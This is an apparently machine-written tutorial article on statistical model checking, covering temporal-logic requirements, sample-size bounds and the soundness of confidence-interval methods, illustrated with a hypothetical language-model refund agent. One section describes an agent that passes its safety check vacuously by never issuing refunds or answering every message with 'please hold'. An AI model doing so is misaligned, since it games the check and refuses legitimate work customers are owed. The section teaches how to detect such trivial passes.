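# Statistical model checking as a middle ground between formal proof and benchmark testing

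## What statistical model checking is

Statistical model checking is a method for finding out how reliably a system meets a precisely written requirement. An engineer runs the system many times and checks each run against the requirement. A statistical calculation on the results then gives a verdict and a bound on the chance that the verdict is wrong. Computer scientists developed the method for systems that involve chance, such as communication protocols and engine controllers, which are often too large to analyse exhaustively.

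A run, or trace, is one execution of the system, recorded as a sequence of states or events. A requirement, or property, is a condition that each run either satisfies or violates. Researchers usually write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events.

For example, an online shop might use a language model as a customer-service agent that can look up orders, check customers' identities and issue refunds. The shop requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. One run is one conversation, including a log of every action the agent takes. A run satisfies the requirement if the agent verifies the customer and then issues the refund, or if it issues no refund at all, as in a conversation about a late parcel. A run violates the requirement if the agent issues the refund and checks the customer's identity a minute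 later, even if the customer turns out to be genuine.

Before deploying the agent, the shop could look for a proof that covers every conversation the agent might have, rely on the agent's score on a standard test, or sample conversations and calculate how far off the sample's results might be.

### Proof over every run

Model checking automates the proof. Clarke developed the technique with E. A. Emerson and A. P. Sistla in the early 1980s, while J. P. Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently arrived at a similar one in Grenoble, according to his one-page retrospective, *Model Checking*. The engineer supplies a model of the system's possible states and the moves between them. A state records the value of every variable at one moment. A program then searches the states for a violation of the requirement. If it finds one, it prints the run that leads there, which helps engineers track down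 obscure errors. If it finds none, the requirement holds for every run of the model. Engineers have used the technique successfully on computer hardware and communication protocols.

When a system involves chance, model checking can determine whether the probability of an event is below a given limit, such as whether an engine controller has a probability below 0.001 of failing to deliver the right mixture of fuel and air. Exact model checking computes this probability from the full model, without sampling.

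The obstacle is the number of states. Ten on-off switches have 2^10, or 1,024, joint settings, and each further switch doubles the number. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Tripakis (2019) notes in the lecture slides *State explosion* that a modern model checker easily handles 1,024 states, whereas the fastest cache memory of a single processor core alone has 2^512,000 possible states. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, put the general limit of numerical methods at about 10^7 to 10^8 states, and add that real control systems easily exceed it.

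That limit is a rule of thumb, and very regular systems can exceed it. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, timed the exact model checker PRISM on the "dining philosophers", a standard puzzle in which diners around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. PRISM can store a model in compressed form, and a table of identical diners compresses well. It handled 25 philosophers, a model with about 10^24 states, in roughly 41 minutes, but ran out of memory at 30. Clarke considers the state explosion unavoidable in the worst case, although researchers have made considerable progress on kinds of system that are common in practice.

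The refund agent has none of this regularity. A state would have to include everything the customer and the agent have written so far, and a single twenty-word message from a vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10^80 combinations. Nobody can list all of this agent's conversations, though people still debate how much proof can achieve for AI systems.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It needs no model of the system's inner workings, and the result is typically a single number, the share of tasks solved. That number is often reported without any estimate of how much it would change if the test were run again. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.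 It can also be unclear what the number measures. Most of the articles defined the ability or quality they meant to measure, but the review classed 47.8 percent of those definitions as contested, including that of "harmlessness".

The missing error bound matters in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by language-model agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that the agents must fix. Most papers on such agents report one attempt per task, but the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt the researchers counted. Some of the variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next word. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026),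 one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300. The difference then fell to 0.0035, with a margin of error that included zero.

Evaluators can fix these faults, which lie in how benchmarks are run. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times independently and calculating beforehand how many runs the comparison needs. A benchmark that followed this advice, set a precise pass-or-fail requirement, and drew its tasks at random from a stated population would effectively be statistical model checking.

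### The sampling loop

Sampling gets around the state explosion because the procedure never lists the states. It follows one run at a time:

1. Start the system afresh and record one run, independent of the earlier ones.
2. Check the run against the requirement.
3. Add one to the number of runs, and, if the run satisfied the requirement, one to the number of successes.
4. Apply a statistical stopping rule to the two counts. If the evidence is still too thin, go back to step 1.
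5. Report the verdict with its error bound.

Versions of the method differ in their stopping rules. Some fix the number of runs in advance, while others, including the algorithm Zuliani and colleagues give, test the counts after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive.

A complete statistical model checking tool combines a simulator that produces runs, a monitor that checks them and a statistical algorithm, according to the survey *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, Delahaye and Bensalem, 2010). The algorithm's only input is a yes or no for each run, so it can be used on very different systems. *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems (extended version)* (2025) applies statistical model checking to the circuits that route data between the parts of a chip. The toolset also included an exact checker, but the engineers relied mainly on sampling because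 it scales better. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies a statistical model checker, MultiVeStA, to a simulation of residential segregation in which a language model makes part of one resident's decision. MultiVeStA treats the simulation as a black box and runs it as many times as the user's requested accuracy requires.

Sampling is not always faster. When Hérault and colleagues compared their sampling tool with PRISM, PRISM took 0.4 seconds for three philosophers and the sampling tool took 35. PRISM was still faster at 20 philosophers, but at 25 it took about 41 minutes and sampling took 9. The sampling tool went on to handle 100 philosophers in 2 hours and 19 minutes. Its time grew because more philosophers required longer runs, but it used very little memory because it never stored more than one run at a time. Its answers were approximate, and it was set to come within 0.01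 of the true probability, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of a larger error.

### Distribution, independence and confidence

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as one sixth to each face of a fair die. In the refund example, each outcome is a whole conversation. Conversations vary by chance because customers bring different requests and because the language model normally picks each next word at random from weighted alternatives. The quantity of interest is p, the unknown probability that a conversation drawn from this distribution satisfies the requirement.

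Two runs are independent if the outcome of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged, as with two tosses of a coin. Runs would not be independent if the agent kept notes between conversations and one wrong note led it to skip the identity check for the rest of the day. A thousand conversations from that day could hold little more information than one, and counting them as a thousand independent runs would make the result seem more accurate than it is.

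Suppose the shop records 5,000 independent conversations and 4,850 of them satisfy the requirement. The natural estimate of p is 4,850/5,000, or 0.97. A second batch of 5,000 would probably give a slightly different figure, so the shop reports a confidence interval, which is a range around the estimate. Here it could report 0.95 to 0.99 at a confidence level of 95 percent. The half-width, written ε, is the distance from the middle of the interval to either end, here 0.02.

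The confidence level describes the procedure that produced the interval. If the shop repeated that procedure many times, with 5,000 fresh conversations each time, at least 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain p. The shop cannot tell whether any particular interval contains p. The confidence level does not measure how well the agent behaves, so the shop could estimate the failure rate at 95 percent confidence even if the agent broke the rule in half of its conversations.

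### Two questions and their origin

*30 years of Statistical Model Checking* (Larsen and Legay, 2020) traces the idea to a 1991 article by Larsen and Arne Skou, who used statistical tests to check properties of probabilistic systems. Today's field grew from two later papers that addressed different questions.

*Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) gives a procedure for deciding whether the probability is above a threshold θ. For example, the shop might decide to deploy the agent only if p is at least 0.99. The procedure needs only sample runs from the system, and the user sets two error limits in advance. α is the largest acceptable probability of rejecting an agent that meets the threshold, and β is the largest acceptable probability of accepting one that falls short. No manageable number of runs can separate an agent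 just above θ from one just below it, so the user also chooses a narrow band around θ within which either verdict is acceptable.

Two years later, Hérault and colleagues estimated p itself. Their user chooses a half-width and a confidence level, and a formula gives the number of runs in advance. They presented this as an advantage over the earlier procedure, whose number of runs depends on the outcomes. But when p lies far from θ, testing p against the threshold can take fewer runs than estimating p well, as Zuliani and colleagues point out. That test may be enough for a team that only has to decide whether to deploy.

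### The assumptions behind the error bound

The mathematical error bound requires, among other things, that the runs be independent draws from a single, well-defined distribution. If the supplier replaces the language model halfway through the test, the tally combines results from two different agents and doesn't accurately describe either. There may also be no such distribution, because some models contain choices to which nobody has assigned probabilities. Legay and colleagues warn that the basic method cannot handle systems that combine such choices with chance. The refund agent has this problem until someone assigns probabilities to how its customers might behave.

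The method also assumes that a judge, whether a person or a program, can correctly decide in finite time whether each run satisfied the requirement. This is simple if the requirement concerns the order of two log entries. It is harder to decide whether the agent verified an identity if it only accepted a name and postcode that anyone could have copied from a parcel label. If the judge is sometimes wrong, the tally reflects the judge's errors as well as the agent's conduct. Younes and Simmons showed how to adjust the test for imprecise verdicts, but the adjustment requires more runs and known limits on how often the verdicts are wrong.

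Finally, the test conversations have to come from the distribution the agent will face in use. Suppose the agent satisfies the requirement in 99.9 percent of conversations with honest customers and in 60 percent of those with impostors. If one tester in a hundred plays an impostor, p is about 0.995. If one real customer in five is an impostor, p is about 0.92 for the same agent. No number of additional test conversations with the original mix would reveal the difference. There is little reason to assume that existing benchmarks reflect real use. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3 percent of benchmarks drew their tasks only from conveniently available data, another 27.0 percent did so in part, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

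## Writing a requirement that a single run can settle

Requirements written in bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL) are unambiguous, and a finite recording of a run is always enough to decide whether the run meets them. "Linear" means a formula describes one run at a time, as a single line of successive states. "Bounded" means every statement about the future has a time limit.

### The operators

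The smallest formulas are atomic statements, which are plain facts about the state at one moment. Zuliani and colleagues use comparisons between a variable and a number, such as "speed ≥ 50". A yes-or-no fact is then a variable that equals 1 or 0. The refund agent needs three of these:

- *verified* is true from the step at which the customer passes the identity check until the end of the conversation.
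- *refund* is true only at a step at which the agent issues a refund.
- *resolved* is true once the agent has closed the case with the outcome that the shop's rules prescribe, which may be a refund, a justified refusal or news of a late parcel.

Suppose each entry in the log takes one unit of time. A short conversation, Run A, might look like this:

| Step | Event | verified | refund | resolved |
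|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customer asks for a refund | no | no | no |
| 1 | Agent looks up the order | no | no | no |
| 2 | Customer passes the identity check | yes | no | no |
| 3 | Agent issues the refund | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | Agent closes the case | yes | no | yes |

A formula is true or false at each step of a run, and the run satisfies the formula if it is true at step 0. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) have their ordinary meanings. "Until" is the only basic operator that deals with time. The formula φ U≤t ψ is true if ψ holds at some step no more than t units from now and φ holds at every step before that one, starting with the present step.

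"Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations. F≤t ψ, "eventually within t", stands for true U≤t ψ, which places no condition on the earlier steps. G≤t ψ, "always up to t", stands for ¬F≤t ¬ψ, meaning that ψ does not fail at any point in the next t units. On Run A the operators work out as follows:

| Formula | Value at step 0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ¬verified | true | The check comes at step 2 |
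| verified ∧ refund | false | Both hold only at step 3 |
| ¬refund U≤4 verified | true | *verified* holds at step 2, and there is no refund at steps 0 and 1 |
| F≤2 refund | false | The refund comes at step 3 |
| G≤2 ¬refund | true | There is no refund at steps 0, 1 and 2 |
| G≤3 ¬refund | false | The refund at step 3 is within the limit |

### The refund rule as a formula

An obvious way to write the shop's rule is ¬refund U≤40 verified, "no refund until the customer is verified". Run A satisfies it, but a conversation about a late parcel does not, because "until" requires its second part to happen and nobody checks an identity in that conversation. The shop only wants to forbid refunds that come too early. It can do so by describing the forbidden pattern, in which the customer remains unverified until a refund, and negating it:

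¬(¬verified U≤40 refund)

In Run A, the only refund comes at step 3. The forbidden pattern would occur only if *verified* were false at steps 0, 1 and 2, but it is true at step 2. So the part in brackets is false, its negation is true, and the run passes.

Run B has the same events with steps 2 and 3 swapped, so the agent issues the refund at step 2 and checks the customer's identity at step 3. Because *verified* is false at steps 0 and 1 and a refund follows at step 2, the part in brackets is true, and the run fails despite the later check.

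This pattern is common enough to have its own operator, "release". *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defines "φ releases ψ" as ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ), meaning that ψ must hold until φ lifts the obligation. Here the obligation is to issue no refund, and verification lifts it.

The formula also settles cases that the English sentence leaves open. If one log entry recorded the check and the refund together, the run would fail, because *verified* has to be true at an earlier step than the refund. An unchecked refund at step 41 would pass because it is outside the limit, so the shop should end every conversation by step 40 or raise the limit.

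### Passing by doing nothing

An agent that never issues a refund satisfies the formula in every conversation, and so does one that answers every message with "please hold". Researchers call this vacuous satisfaction. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which holds in a system that never makes a request. They consider the problem serious in practice because it misleads users into thinking a system is correct. According to *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, errors in the model or the requirement can cause vacuous satisfaction, so engineers have reason to be suspicious of a successful check as well as a failed one.

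Under the original formal definition, which Gurfinkel and Chechik attribute to Beer and colleagues, a pass is vacuous if changing part of the formula would not affect the result. The shop can check for this by replacing *verified* with "false", so that the formula forbids all refunds within 40 steps. Any run that still passes provides no evidence about the agent's identity checks.

Counting these runs separately can change the result considerably. In the shop's sample, 4,850 of 5,000 conversations satisfied the refund rule. If 4,700 of those 4,850 contained no refund, then only 150 of the 300 conversations with a refund followed the rule, and the agent skipped the check in the other 150.

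However, separate counts would not expose an agent that refuses everyone. To catch that, the shop needs a second requirement, F≤40 resolved, which the "please hold" agent fails every time. Testing the two formulas separately, rather than joining them with "and", means the shop could set a different threshold for each, such as 99.9 percent for identity checks and 90 percent for resolved cases. Whether a case is resolved is also harder to judge than the order of two log entries.

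### How long to record a run

The time limits in a formula determine how much of a run is needed to check it. Zuliani and colleagues define the sampling bound #(φ) of a formula φ by starting with its innermost parts. An atomic statement has a bound of 0, and "not" leaves the bound unchanged. A formula joined by "and" or "or" has the larger of its two parts' bounds. "Until within t" adds t to the larger of its parts' bounds.

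The refund rule has a bound of 40, because its single "until" adds 40 to atomic statements with a bound of 0. Limits add up when one temporal operator sits inside another. Suppose the shop also requires that whenever a customer complains during the first 40 steps, the agent hands over to a human within 5 steps:

G≤40 (¬complaint ∨ F≤5 handover)

The bound is 40 + 5 = 45, since a customer may complain at step 40 and the agent then has until step 45.

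Zuliani and colleagues prove that two runs which agree up to the sampling bound always receive the same verdict, whatever happens after it. The proof builds up the formula from its parts, starting with atomic statements, whose truth depends only on the present state. "Not", "and" and "or" need no more of the run than their parts do. "Until within t" requires evaluating its parts at most t units ahead, and each part needs only its own bound from there. The judge can therefore stop at the bound, and often earlier. For example, the refund at step 2 is enough to decide Run B.

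Some runs end before the bound, as Run A does at step 4. The usual convention is to treat the final state as repeating forever. Run A's final state contains no refund, so the repetition cannot create a violation.

The bound limits the time that passes in the system, which is not always the same as the number of steps. If the shop set its limit at 40 minutes, an agent caught in a loop of very fast database queries could produce a huge log before time ran out. Zuliani and colleagues warn that discarding slow runs like this one may bias the result. The discarded conversations could well be the ones in which the agent was failing.

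### Adding the probability

So far each formula gives a verdict on one run. To make a claim about the agent as a whole, Zuliani and colleagues put a probability operator in front. P≥θ(φ) is true of a system if a random run satisfies φ with probability at least θ. The shop's full requirement might be:

P≥0.99(¬(¬verified U≤40 refund))

Donzé and Maler point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that each run either passes or fails, and that the probability applies to the whole set of possible runs.

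Run B alone would refute a requirement that every conversation follow the rule, but it does not refute the requirement with the probability operator. An agent that breaks the rule in one conversation out of 200 has p = 0.995, which meets the threshold of 0.99, even though a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about 25 violations. Whether the requirement holds depends on the total probability of the violating runs, so the tester needs statistics to decide it.

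### Probabilities inside formulas

BLTL with one probability operator on the outside cannot express every useful requirement. The shop might want conversations to reach a safe point quickly, where "safe" means that the agent will very probably resolve the case from there:

P≥0.95(F≤10 P≥0.99(F≤30 resolved))

Two older logics allow this nesting. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes systems that change in discrete steps, and continuous stochastic logic (CSL) describes systems that can change at any moment. Younes and Simmons used CSL for their sampling procedure.

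One run cannot settle the inner claim, because that claim concerns all the ways the conversation might continue from a given point. The tester has to return to that point and sample many continuations. This is possible in a simulator that can start from any state, but not with a human customer, who remembers what was said after that point.

Sampling the continuations also introduces errors into the verdicts on the outer runs. Suppose that p is 0.95 and that each verdict has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong in either direction. By Younes and Simmons's formula, the expected share of runs that the judge passes could then be anywhere from 0.9405 to 0.9505, and the outer test has to allow for that whole range. The inner tests also need more samples, because the example above may require a separate inner test at each of the eleven steps from 0 to 10. To keep the combined error within its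 limit, the procedure may have to divide one of the permitted error probabilities by eleven. Stating the requirement without nesting, where possible, saves many runs.

### Scoring a narrow pass

A yes or no also doesn't show how close a run came to failing. This matters most for physical systems, whose states are measurements. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes such systems in continuous time. Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit simulation in which a signal x must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, x must also come between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

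Donzé and Maler replace the verdict with a score, called robustness, that is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. The score of an atomic statement such as "x is below 6" is its margin, which is 0.1 when x is 5.9. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin, "eventually" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. A run whose margins are 4, 0.1 and 3 therefore scores 0.1 on "always below 6". Any other run that differs from it by less than 0.1 at every moment must also pass.

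Fainekos and Pappas show why this is useful with two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One passes comfortably, but the other passes so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail.

The same score gives little information about the refund agent, because there is no natural distance between a verified customer and an unverified one. Donzé and Maler's second score is more relevant because it measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. If the agent resolves a case at step 39 of a 40-step limit, the run passes with one step to spare. Engineers can use these scores to find near misses, but the sampling loop counts only passes and failures.

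### Requirements without a time limit

Engineers sometimes require that something eventually happen, without setting a deadline. A run that reaches the goal satisfies the requirement. A run that has not reached it after a million steps might still reach it on the next, so there is no step at which the checker can record a failure. A requirement that something always holds has the opposite problem, since a run can violate it at any step but can never finish satisfying it.

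Hérault and colleagues suggested trying longer and longer runs, but gave no rule for when to stop. In *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha extended sampling to "until" requirements that have no limit. In their 2005 version, a run stops when it reaches a state from which it cannot reach the goal. To check whether a state is of this kind, the procedure starts more runs from it and looks for any path to the goal. It ends each of these extra runs with a small fixed probability at every step, so none can continue forever.

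Besides ordinary runs, the method needs new runs started from chosen states. *A bounded statistical approach for model checking of unbounded until properties* (He, Jennings and colleagues, 2010) identifies two further drawbacks. The user must supply a parameter that they are unlikely to get right, and the results are valid only for models without loops, which excludes even a simple protocol that returns to an earlier state to resend a lost message. The paper avoids both problems by converting the question into one with a time limit on a modified model, but this requires a full map of the system's possible transitions.

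The method in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, by Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, requires only a lower limit, p_min, on the probability of any transition that can occur. It applies to Markov chains, models in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next. The procedure checks whether each run has become trapped in a group of states. If the group had an exit, the run would take it with probability at least p_min each time it reached the state with that exit. After k visits to every state in the group, the chance of having missed an exit is at most (1 − p_min)^k. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state give 99 percent confidence that the run is trapped, and the judge can then decide whether the goal is still possible. Because each run's verdict now has a small chance of being wrong, the final test has to use a narrower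 tolerance band around the threshold, known as the indifference region.

The method's speed depends heavily on the system. In one of Daca and colleagues' experiments, it took 5.8 seconds on a model with 750 million states, while the exact checker in PRISM ran out of memory. In another, where the rarest transition had a probability of about 5 in 10 million, it took 570 seconds and the exact checker took 1.4 seconds.

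The refund agent would be a very poor candidate for this procedure. Its state includes everything written so far, so no state recurs while the conversation continues, and the procedure would have no repeated visits to count. The probability of its least likely next word may also be far below one in a million. The shop can avoid this problem by closing every conversation at step 40. The limited and unlimited versions of its requirements then have the same result on every run, though a case that needed 41 steps counts as a failure.

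## Estimating a probability from a number of runs

After writing its requirement, the shop has to decide how many conversations to record. The estimate p̂ is the share of the n recorded runs that satisfy the requirement. The shop wants p̂ to be within ε of the true probability p with probability at least c.

### A formula for the number of runs

In 1959 Okamoto proved a limit on how often a sample flatters the system. For n independent runs,

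P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The probability of overestimating p by ε or more shrinks exponentially as the number of runs n grows. A standard proof uses the number of successes S, whose average is np. For any positive s, the probability that S exceeds np by at least nε is at most the average of e^(s(S − np)) divided by e^(snε), because a positive quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Since the runs are independent, the average of e^(s(S − np)) is a product of n factors, one for each run, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). Choosing s = 4ε minimizes this bound and gives e^(−2nε²).

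The same limit applies to underestimates, so the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to be no more than 1 − c gives the number of runs:

2e^(−2nε²) ≤ 1 − c

2nε² ≥ ln(2/(1 − c))

n ≥ ln(2/(1 − c)) / (2ε²)

Computer scientists call this the Okamoto bound or the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, since Hoeffding later proved a more general inequality. For c = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm of 2/0.05 is about 3.689. Dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,444.4, so the shop needs 18,445 conversations. Other choices give:

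| Confidence level c | Half-width ε | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 73,778 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 38,005 |
| 0.9999999999 | 0.01 | 118,595 |

Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, because the formula divides by ε squared. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs, because confidence enters only through a logarithm. Cutting the permitted chance of error by a factor of fifty, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, roughly doubles the number of runs.

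The number of states in the system does not appear in the formula. Estimating a coin's bias to within 0.01 takes as many runs as estimating how often the refund agent follows its rule, because each run gives only a pass or a fail. Larger systems can still take longer to test, as the dining philosophers did.

The shop can also solve the formula for ε to find how precise a given sample is. For its 5,000 conversations, ε = √(3.689/10,000), or 0.0192. Rounded up to 0.02, this is the half-width of the interval from 0.95 to 0.99 that the shop reported for its 4,850 successes.

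### The Clopper-Pearson interval

That interval is much wider than necessary. Okamoto's inequality uses one simple expression for every value of p, and that expression overstates the probability of an error. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method instead uses the exact probability of each number of successes.

The lower end of the method's 95 percent interval is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5 percent. The upper end is the value at which a result at least as bad would have that probability. With 4,850 successes in 5,000 conversations, the interval runs from about 0.965 to 0.975. It is roughly a quarter as wide as the earlier one, and the shop did not have to record any more conversations.

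By construction, the interval lies entirely above the true p only if the number of successes is so high that, given p, the probability of getting at least that many is below 2.5 percent. Such high counts have a combined probability of at most 2.5 percent. The same holds for counts that are too low, so the interval misses p at most 5 percent of the time, whatever p is.

The width now depends on the result, which makes it harder to plan the number of runs. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that the interval is widest when half the runs succeed. A tester can therefore find the smallest n for which that interval is narrow enough, then record n runs. For c = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives this number as 9,701, just over half of the 18,445 that Okamoto's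 bound requires.

Far fewer than 9,701 runs are enough for an agent that passes 97 percent of them, but the shop cannot assume in advance that its agent is that good. It can test in two steps, dividing its permitted 5 percent chance of error between them. Suppose it records 1,000 conversations and 970 pass. Allowing a 1 percent chance of error, it can conclude that p is above 0.953. If it plans the second step for that value and allows the remaining 4 percent, about 2,000 new conversations should be enough to bring ε down to 0.01, or about 3,000 in total. Budde and colleagues consider such two-step procedures sound. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential schemes for frequentist estimation of properties in statistical model checking*, also reduced the number of runs while keeping the error guarantee, using a bound tighter than Okamoto's when p is away from one half.

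### Coverage and soundness

The coverage of a procedure is the probability that the interval it produces contains p. Coverage depends on n and p, so the same procedure can have good coverage for one agent and poor coverage for another. A procedure is sound if its coverage is at least c for every possible p.

A program can calculate coverage exactly. It computes the interval for each possible number of successes from 0 to n, then adds up the probabilities of the success counts whose intervals contain p.

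Many textbooks teach the normal interval, also known as the Wald interval, which for 95 percent confidence is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval relies on p̂ roughly following a bell curve when n is large. It also uses p̂ in place of the unknown p to estimate how much p̂ varies between samples, which fails badly when p is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the agent follows the rule with probability 0.99 and the shop records 100 conversations. There is a 37 percent chance that all 100 pass, in which case p̂ is 1 and the estimated standard error is 0. The interval then runs from 1 to 1, which implies that the agent never breaks the rule. Because this interval excludes 0.99, the shop's reported 95 percent coverage is really only about 63 percent. A sound interval would allow for failures that the sample missed.

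The normal interval can also be unreliable at less extreme values of p. Budde and colleagues calculated coverage for 50 runs at a claimed confidence of 90 percent. The normal interval's coverage fell below 90 percent for many values of p, while the Clopper-Pearson interval's never did. Coverage with Okamoto's bound stayed above 98 percent, so its intervals were much wider than the claimed confidence required. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called the normal interval's coverage "chaotic" and found that common textbook advice on when to use it is unreliable.

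Some alternatives, such as the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, reach the claimed coverage only on average over all values of p. That may be acceptable to a researcher who analyses many unrelated proportions, but the shop has one agent with one p, and good average coverage does not help if coverage is poor at that value. Clopper-Pearson avoids this problem because its coverage never falls below the claimed level. Statisticians often call it the "exact" method, but Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that its coverage is above the claimed level for many values of p.

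It is easy to misjudge whether a method is sound. In 2024, Meggendorfer and two colleagues listed a corrected version of the Wilson interval among the sound methods. A year later, all three co-authored the paper by Budde and colleagues, which classes it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and p is near 0 or 1.

### Methods in existing tools

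Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checking tools, using the tools' published descriptions and, for five tools, a current version or its documentation. Eight tools could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of these used a sound method. Three of those sound methods used Okamoto's bound, which needs more runs than necessary. Ten tools let the user set a half-width and then determined the number of runs automatically. Only two of these ten used a sound method for this, and both used Okamoto's bound.

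PRISM's default method, Student's t interval, was unsound in both settings. This interval is closely related to the normal interval. PRISM's manual also lists the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula as an option. MultiVeSta, the tool researchers applied to the residential segregation simulation, was unsound in the only setting it offered. UPPAAL SMC, which used Clopper-Pearson, was sound for a fixed number of runs but unsound when it set the number automatically.

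The unsound methods are popular partly because they are fast. *Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Nimal, 2010) added several methods to PRISM and compared them. On one example model, with c = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the t interval needed fewer than 9,200 runs, half as many as the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula, and in 100 repetitions it missed the true probability about as often as it was supposed to. A user who saw only such results would have little reason to do twice as many runs. But Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, so it provides most of the saving and keeps the guarantee.

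### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

UPPAAL SMC lost the guarantee because it computed the interval after every run and stopped as soon as the half-width was at most ε. This stopping rule is called the Chow-Robbins method when it uses the normal interval. Chow and Robbins proved that its coverage approaches c as ε approaches 0, but this does not guarantee the claimed coverage for any particular ε.

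The rule goes wrong because the width of the interval depends on the same results as the estimate. A lucky series of passes pushes p̂ towards 1 and narrows the interval, so the test tends to stop when the sample is misleading.

Even Clopper-Pearson intervals are affected. Suppose p is 0.9 and the shop stops testing as soon as its 95 percent interval has a half-width of 0.05 or less. If the first 36 conversations all pass, the test stops with an interval from about 0.903 to 1, which excludes 0.9. The probability of this is 0.9^36, or 2.3 percent. If exactly one of the first 36 fails and the next 18 all pass, the test stops at run 54 with an interval that again lies just above 0.9. The probability of this is 1.4 percent. Together the two cases have a probability of about 3.6 percent, although the interval is supposed to lie entirely above p no more than 2.5 percent of the time. If the shop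 had fixed the number of runs in advance, it would have continued after the lucky streak, and later failures would probably have corrected the estimate.

Looking at the results less often reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tester who computes one interval after 100 runs and another after 200. Each interval may have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one is wrong can be higher. The paper also proves that, for some values of p, a tester who kept computing standard intervals forever would be certain to get one that excludes p.

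Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most research on statistical model checking for Markov decision processes, which are models in which something must choose an action in each state. The algorithms in this research collect runs, compute intervals for the model's unknown probabilities, and collect more runs if the result is too imprecise. Most of them use the full permitted error again in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

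One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the planned looks. The shop could check its results after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 conversations and so on, allowing an error of 2.5 percent at the first look, 1.25 percent at the second, and half the previous amount at each later one. The total would never exceed 5 percent, however often the shop looked.

Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which give an interval after each run such that, with probability at least c, all the intervals contain p. One way to build them is to imagine, for each candidate value q, a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against q. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by the probability of the new outcome predicted from the earlier results, divided by its probability under q. If q is the true value, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The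 95 percent interval therefore consists of all the values of q against which the gambler has not yet reached £20. Because the 1 in 20 limit holds for the whole game, the tester may stop at any time.

In experiments on Markov decision processes, the implementation by Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Part of this reduction comes from other improvements, and the algorithms tested estimate many probabilities at once, so the shop could not necessarily replace 9,701 conversations with 200.

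A method by Chen gave sound results in every test that Budde and colleagues ran, but nobody has proved it sound for p near one half. For many values of p, it also takes more runs than planning with Clopper-Pearson. Parmentier and Legay (2024), in *Adaptive Stopping Algorithms Based on Concentration Inequalities*, likewise say that the saving from early stopping depends on a proof that the stopping rule has the right properties. Such proofs exist for sequential tests, which only decide whether p is above a threshold.

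### Average costs and rewards

Some questions about a system concern an amount, such as how much a conversation costs the shop on average. Model checking researchers call these amounts rewards, even when they are costs, and call the long-run average the expected reward.

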